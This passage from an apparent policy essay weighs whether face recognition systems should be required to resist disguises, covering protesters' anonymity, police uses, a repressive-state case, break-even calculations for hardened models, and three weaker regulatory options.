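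Researchers have rarely weighed such uses. For *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) read the social impact statements in 88 papers on attacks and defences from a leading machine learning conference in 2020. In 62 of them, the researchers treated robustness as good whatever the system was for, and in only 11 did they clearly not. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023), however, proposes a line of research on attacks with legitimate humanitarian aims.

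Campaign groups describe who needs this protection. Big Brother Watch's *Crime and Policing Bill Report Stage Briefing* (2026) lists people who protest against hostile foreign states and fear for their families, critics of their own religious communities, and survivors of sexual violence or harassment. Liberty's *Protest rights* mentions Hong Kong and Uyghur dissidents in Britain. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, calls masks a legitimate form of self-defence against surveillance and warns that fear of identification can keep people away from protests. Privacy International's *How facial recognition technology can be used at a protest* suggests face coverings, face paint and patterned clothes for people who want to stay anonymous.

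One reply is that evasion is a poor safeguard. It protects only people who know which disguise to wear, fails without warning when the software changes, and works equally well for a stalker. EFF and Privacy International caution that such methods are imperfect or may stop working. Legal limits on who may be on a watchlist would protect everyone at the protest, including people without disguises.

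But those limits help only where the state respects them. Big Brother Watch states that British police have already used live face recognition against protesters who were not wanted for any offence. A fragile system doesn't guarantee anonymity either, because the state can change the law instead of the software. According to Liberty, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows police to ban face coverings around designated protests for up to 24 hours and to arrest or fine people who disobey. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Marks's argument in the House of Lords that the purpose could only be to let live face recognition monitor demonstrations. Lord Marks opposed the measure, but his reading fits the arms race that Albert and colleagues predicted.

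A more promising reply separates dodging recognition from impersonating a particular person. Protesters usually want only to dodge. A rule that required resistance only to impersonation would protect bystanders from false matches while leaving most dissidents as hard to recognise as before. This may be technically possible, since extra training in Cohen and Sharif's near-infrared tests halved the success of impersonation but hardly affected dodging. The separation would not be complete, because a disguise worn to dodge recognition can also make the software mistake the wearer for someone else.

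### The case for the police

Potential victims also have rights, and some of them depend on the police finding a dangerous person in time. The Home Office reports that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21% in Croydon during the fixed-camera pilot, although the cameras may not have been the cause. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, a large street festival in London, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or registration rules. Without the software, officers would have had little chance of picking these people out of the crowd.

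Human rights bodies recognise both interests. In *General Comment 37 on the Right of Peaceful Assembly*, the UN Human Rights Committee accepts that surveillance technology can help to detect threats of violence. ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, notes that the document also recognises anonymous participation in protests. The ACLU of Florida concedes that masks can make it harder to identify people who commit crimes, including members of a mob that attacked a protest camp in Los Angeles. But it argues that this doesn't justify taking masks away from peaceful protesters.

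A system that recognises people in disguise is clearly better for the police. They also have a strong argument that someone who isn't on the watchlist loses little by being scanned if the software deletes the image at once. Campaigners answer that this depends on people trusting how the police choose the names, and that those who don't will stay at home.

Yet the police have reason to oppose a rule requiring robustness before deployment, because keeping the cameras off for a year could lead to hundreds fewer arrests by the Metropolitan Police alone.

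Anyone who supports the 2016 recommendation therefore has to accept both the delay and the robust systems. The police would welcome only the robust systems, while many campaigners would welcome only the delay.

### A perfect system in a repressive state

If a government that imprisons its critics had a face recognition system that recognised everyone in any disguise and never confused two people, the system would pass every test of robustness. But each improvement would have made life worse for the people under surveillance, because their only protection was that the system might fail to recognise them.

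This case doesn't contradict the recommendation of Sharif and colleagues, who never claimed that robustness was enough to justify a system. It does show that the seriousness of a failure depends on the system's purpose. If the purpose is to find peaceful critics, failure is desirable, and a rule that encourages suppliers to eliminate it does harm. A rule for legitimate police work would have to require a decision on whether the use is acceptable before any assessment of whether the system is robust enough.

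Keeping the two kinds of customer apart is difficult. Albert and colleagues want suppliers to refuse clients with poor human rights records and not to help anyone harden a system against protesters. They also suggest products that switch themselves off when they detect misuse. They admit that such voluntary measures have had limited success against abusive buyers of spyware. A supplier that makes its model robust to satisfy one democratic country will probably sell the same model elsewhere, and a democratic country can later elect a government that uses its existing cameras differently.

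### A fragile system that nobody wants to fool

An amusement park might use face recognition only to find lost children. A parent would hand over a photograph, the software would search for that child for an hour, and the staff would then delete everything. A pair of toy glasses would defeat the model, but a lost child has no reason to hide from it. The 2016 rule would forbid this system because of a weakness that almost never matters here.

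It might even make the system worse. Suppose that an ordinary model detects 89% of people who behave normally and 30% of people who try to evade it, while a hardened model detects 85% and 60%. Hardening loses 4 percentage points on the first group and gains 30 on the second. The hardened model finds more people overall only if the share who try to evade it is above:

4 / (4 + 30) ≈ 12%

In the park, where the share is close to zero, the hardened model would miss about four more children in every hundred. Gilmer and colleagues report a similar calculation for real image classifiers. One hardened model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice, however often attackers were present.

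Hardening is easier to justify when the people who evade are more dangerous than the rest. If missing one evader is as bad as missing five other people, the break-even share of evaders falls to 4 / (4 + 5 × 30), or about 2.6%. The share among violent suspects sought by police could easily exceed that, so hardening may be worthwhile for those searches and wasteful for the park.

The case is plausible. According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies often use statistical malware detectors that they assume a determined attacker could fool, in situations where few attackers have much to gain by trying.

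The lack of attackers may not last. An abductor would have a reason to disguise a child, and the park might later use the same cameras to search for shoplifters. A rule that depends on the risk of attack would therefore have to be applied again whenever the operator changes whom the system searches for.

### Three weaker rules

Three less demanding versions of the recommendation would still serve part of its purpose. The first would require a system to reach a pass mark against a named list of attacks, such as goggles, printed glasses and heavy makeup. The second would require the system to be no easier to fool than a trained person doing the same task. The third would require the operator to publish how the system performs under attack but would set no pass mark.

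| Objection | Named list of attacks | No worse than a trained person | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system could pass | Escapes, if the mark is attainable | Partly escapes | Escapes |
| Guards can be fooled too | Does not escape | Escapes | Escapes, if people take the same test |
| Other disguises may still work | Does not escape | Does not escape | Partly escapes, because readers can see what is missing |
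| Robustness strengthens the watcher | Mostly escapes, if the list covers only impersonation | Does not escape | Partly escapes |
| Nobody wants to fool the system | Escapes, if each use has its own list | Does not escape | Escapes, apart from the cost of the test |

A named list of disguises gives suppliers a definite target, but they may train their models on those disguises and neglect others. Similarly, the model for handwritten digits resisted small changes but failed completely when the background changed. The authority would have to update the list and keep some of the test disguises secret.

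Requiring a system to be as hard to fool as a trained person could be very demanding for attacks that use calculated patterns, which may hardly affect people. The requirement seems more modest for ordinary errors, since passport officers often accept the wrong face. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness (2019)* calls the gap between people and machines under attack "astonishingly large", although some altered images also fool people who have little time to look. Sharif and colleagues hoped to narrow this gap with software that processes faces more as people do, for example by using visible attributes instead of pixel brightness. The comparison also works only for tasks that both people and machines can do, such as deciding whether two pictures show the same person. A system that is no easier to fool than a guard could still give the state far more power to watch a crowd because of its scale.

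Requiring test results to be published avoids most of the objections because it doesn't ban any system. A police force could still buy a system that detects only 30% of people in snoods, but it would have to disclose that rate, and a court or local council could ask why it bought the system. Publication could help both offenders and protesters choose a disguise. A laboratory can reduce this risk by reporting a detection rate for each broad type of disguise and withholding the exact patterns.

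Publication achieves little if nobody acts on the figures. The British police forces that lobbied for a biased search system might also accept one that tests poorly against disguises. The planned British watchdog would have the power to intervene. The government has promised the watchdog independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, but its announcement does not mention tests with people trying to evade the cameras.
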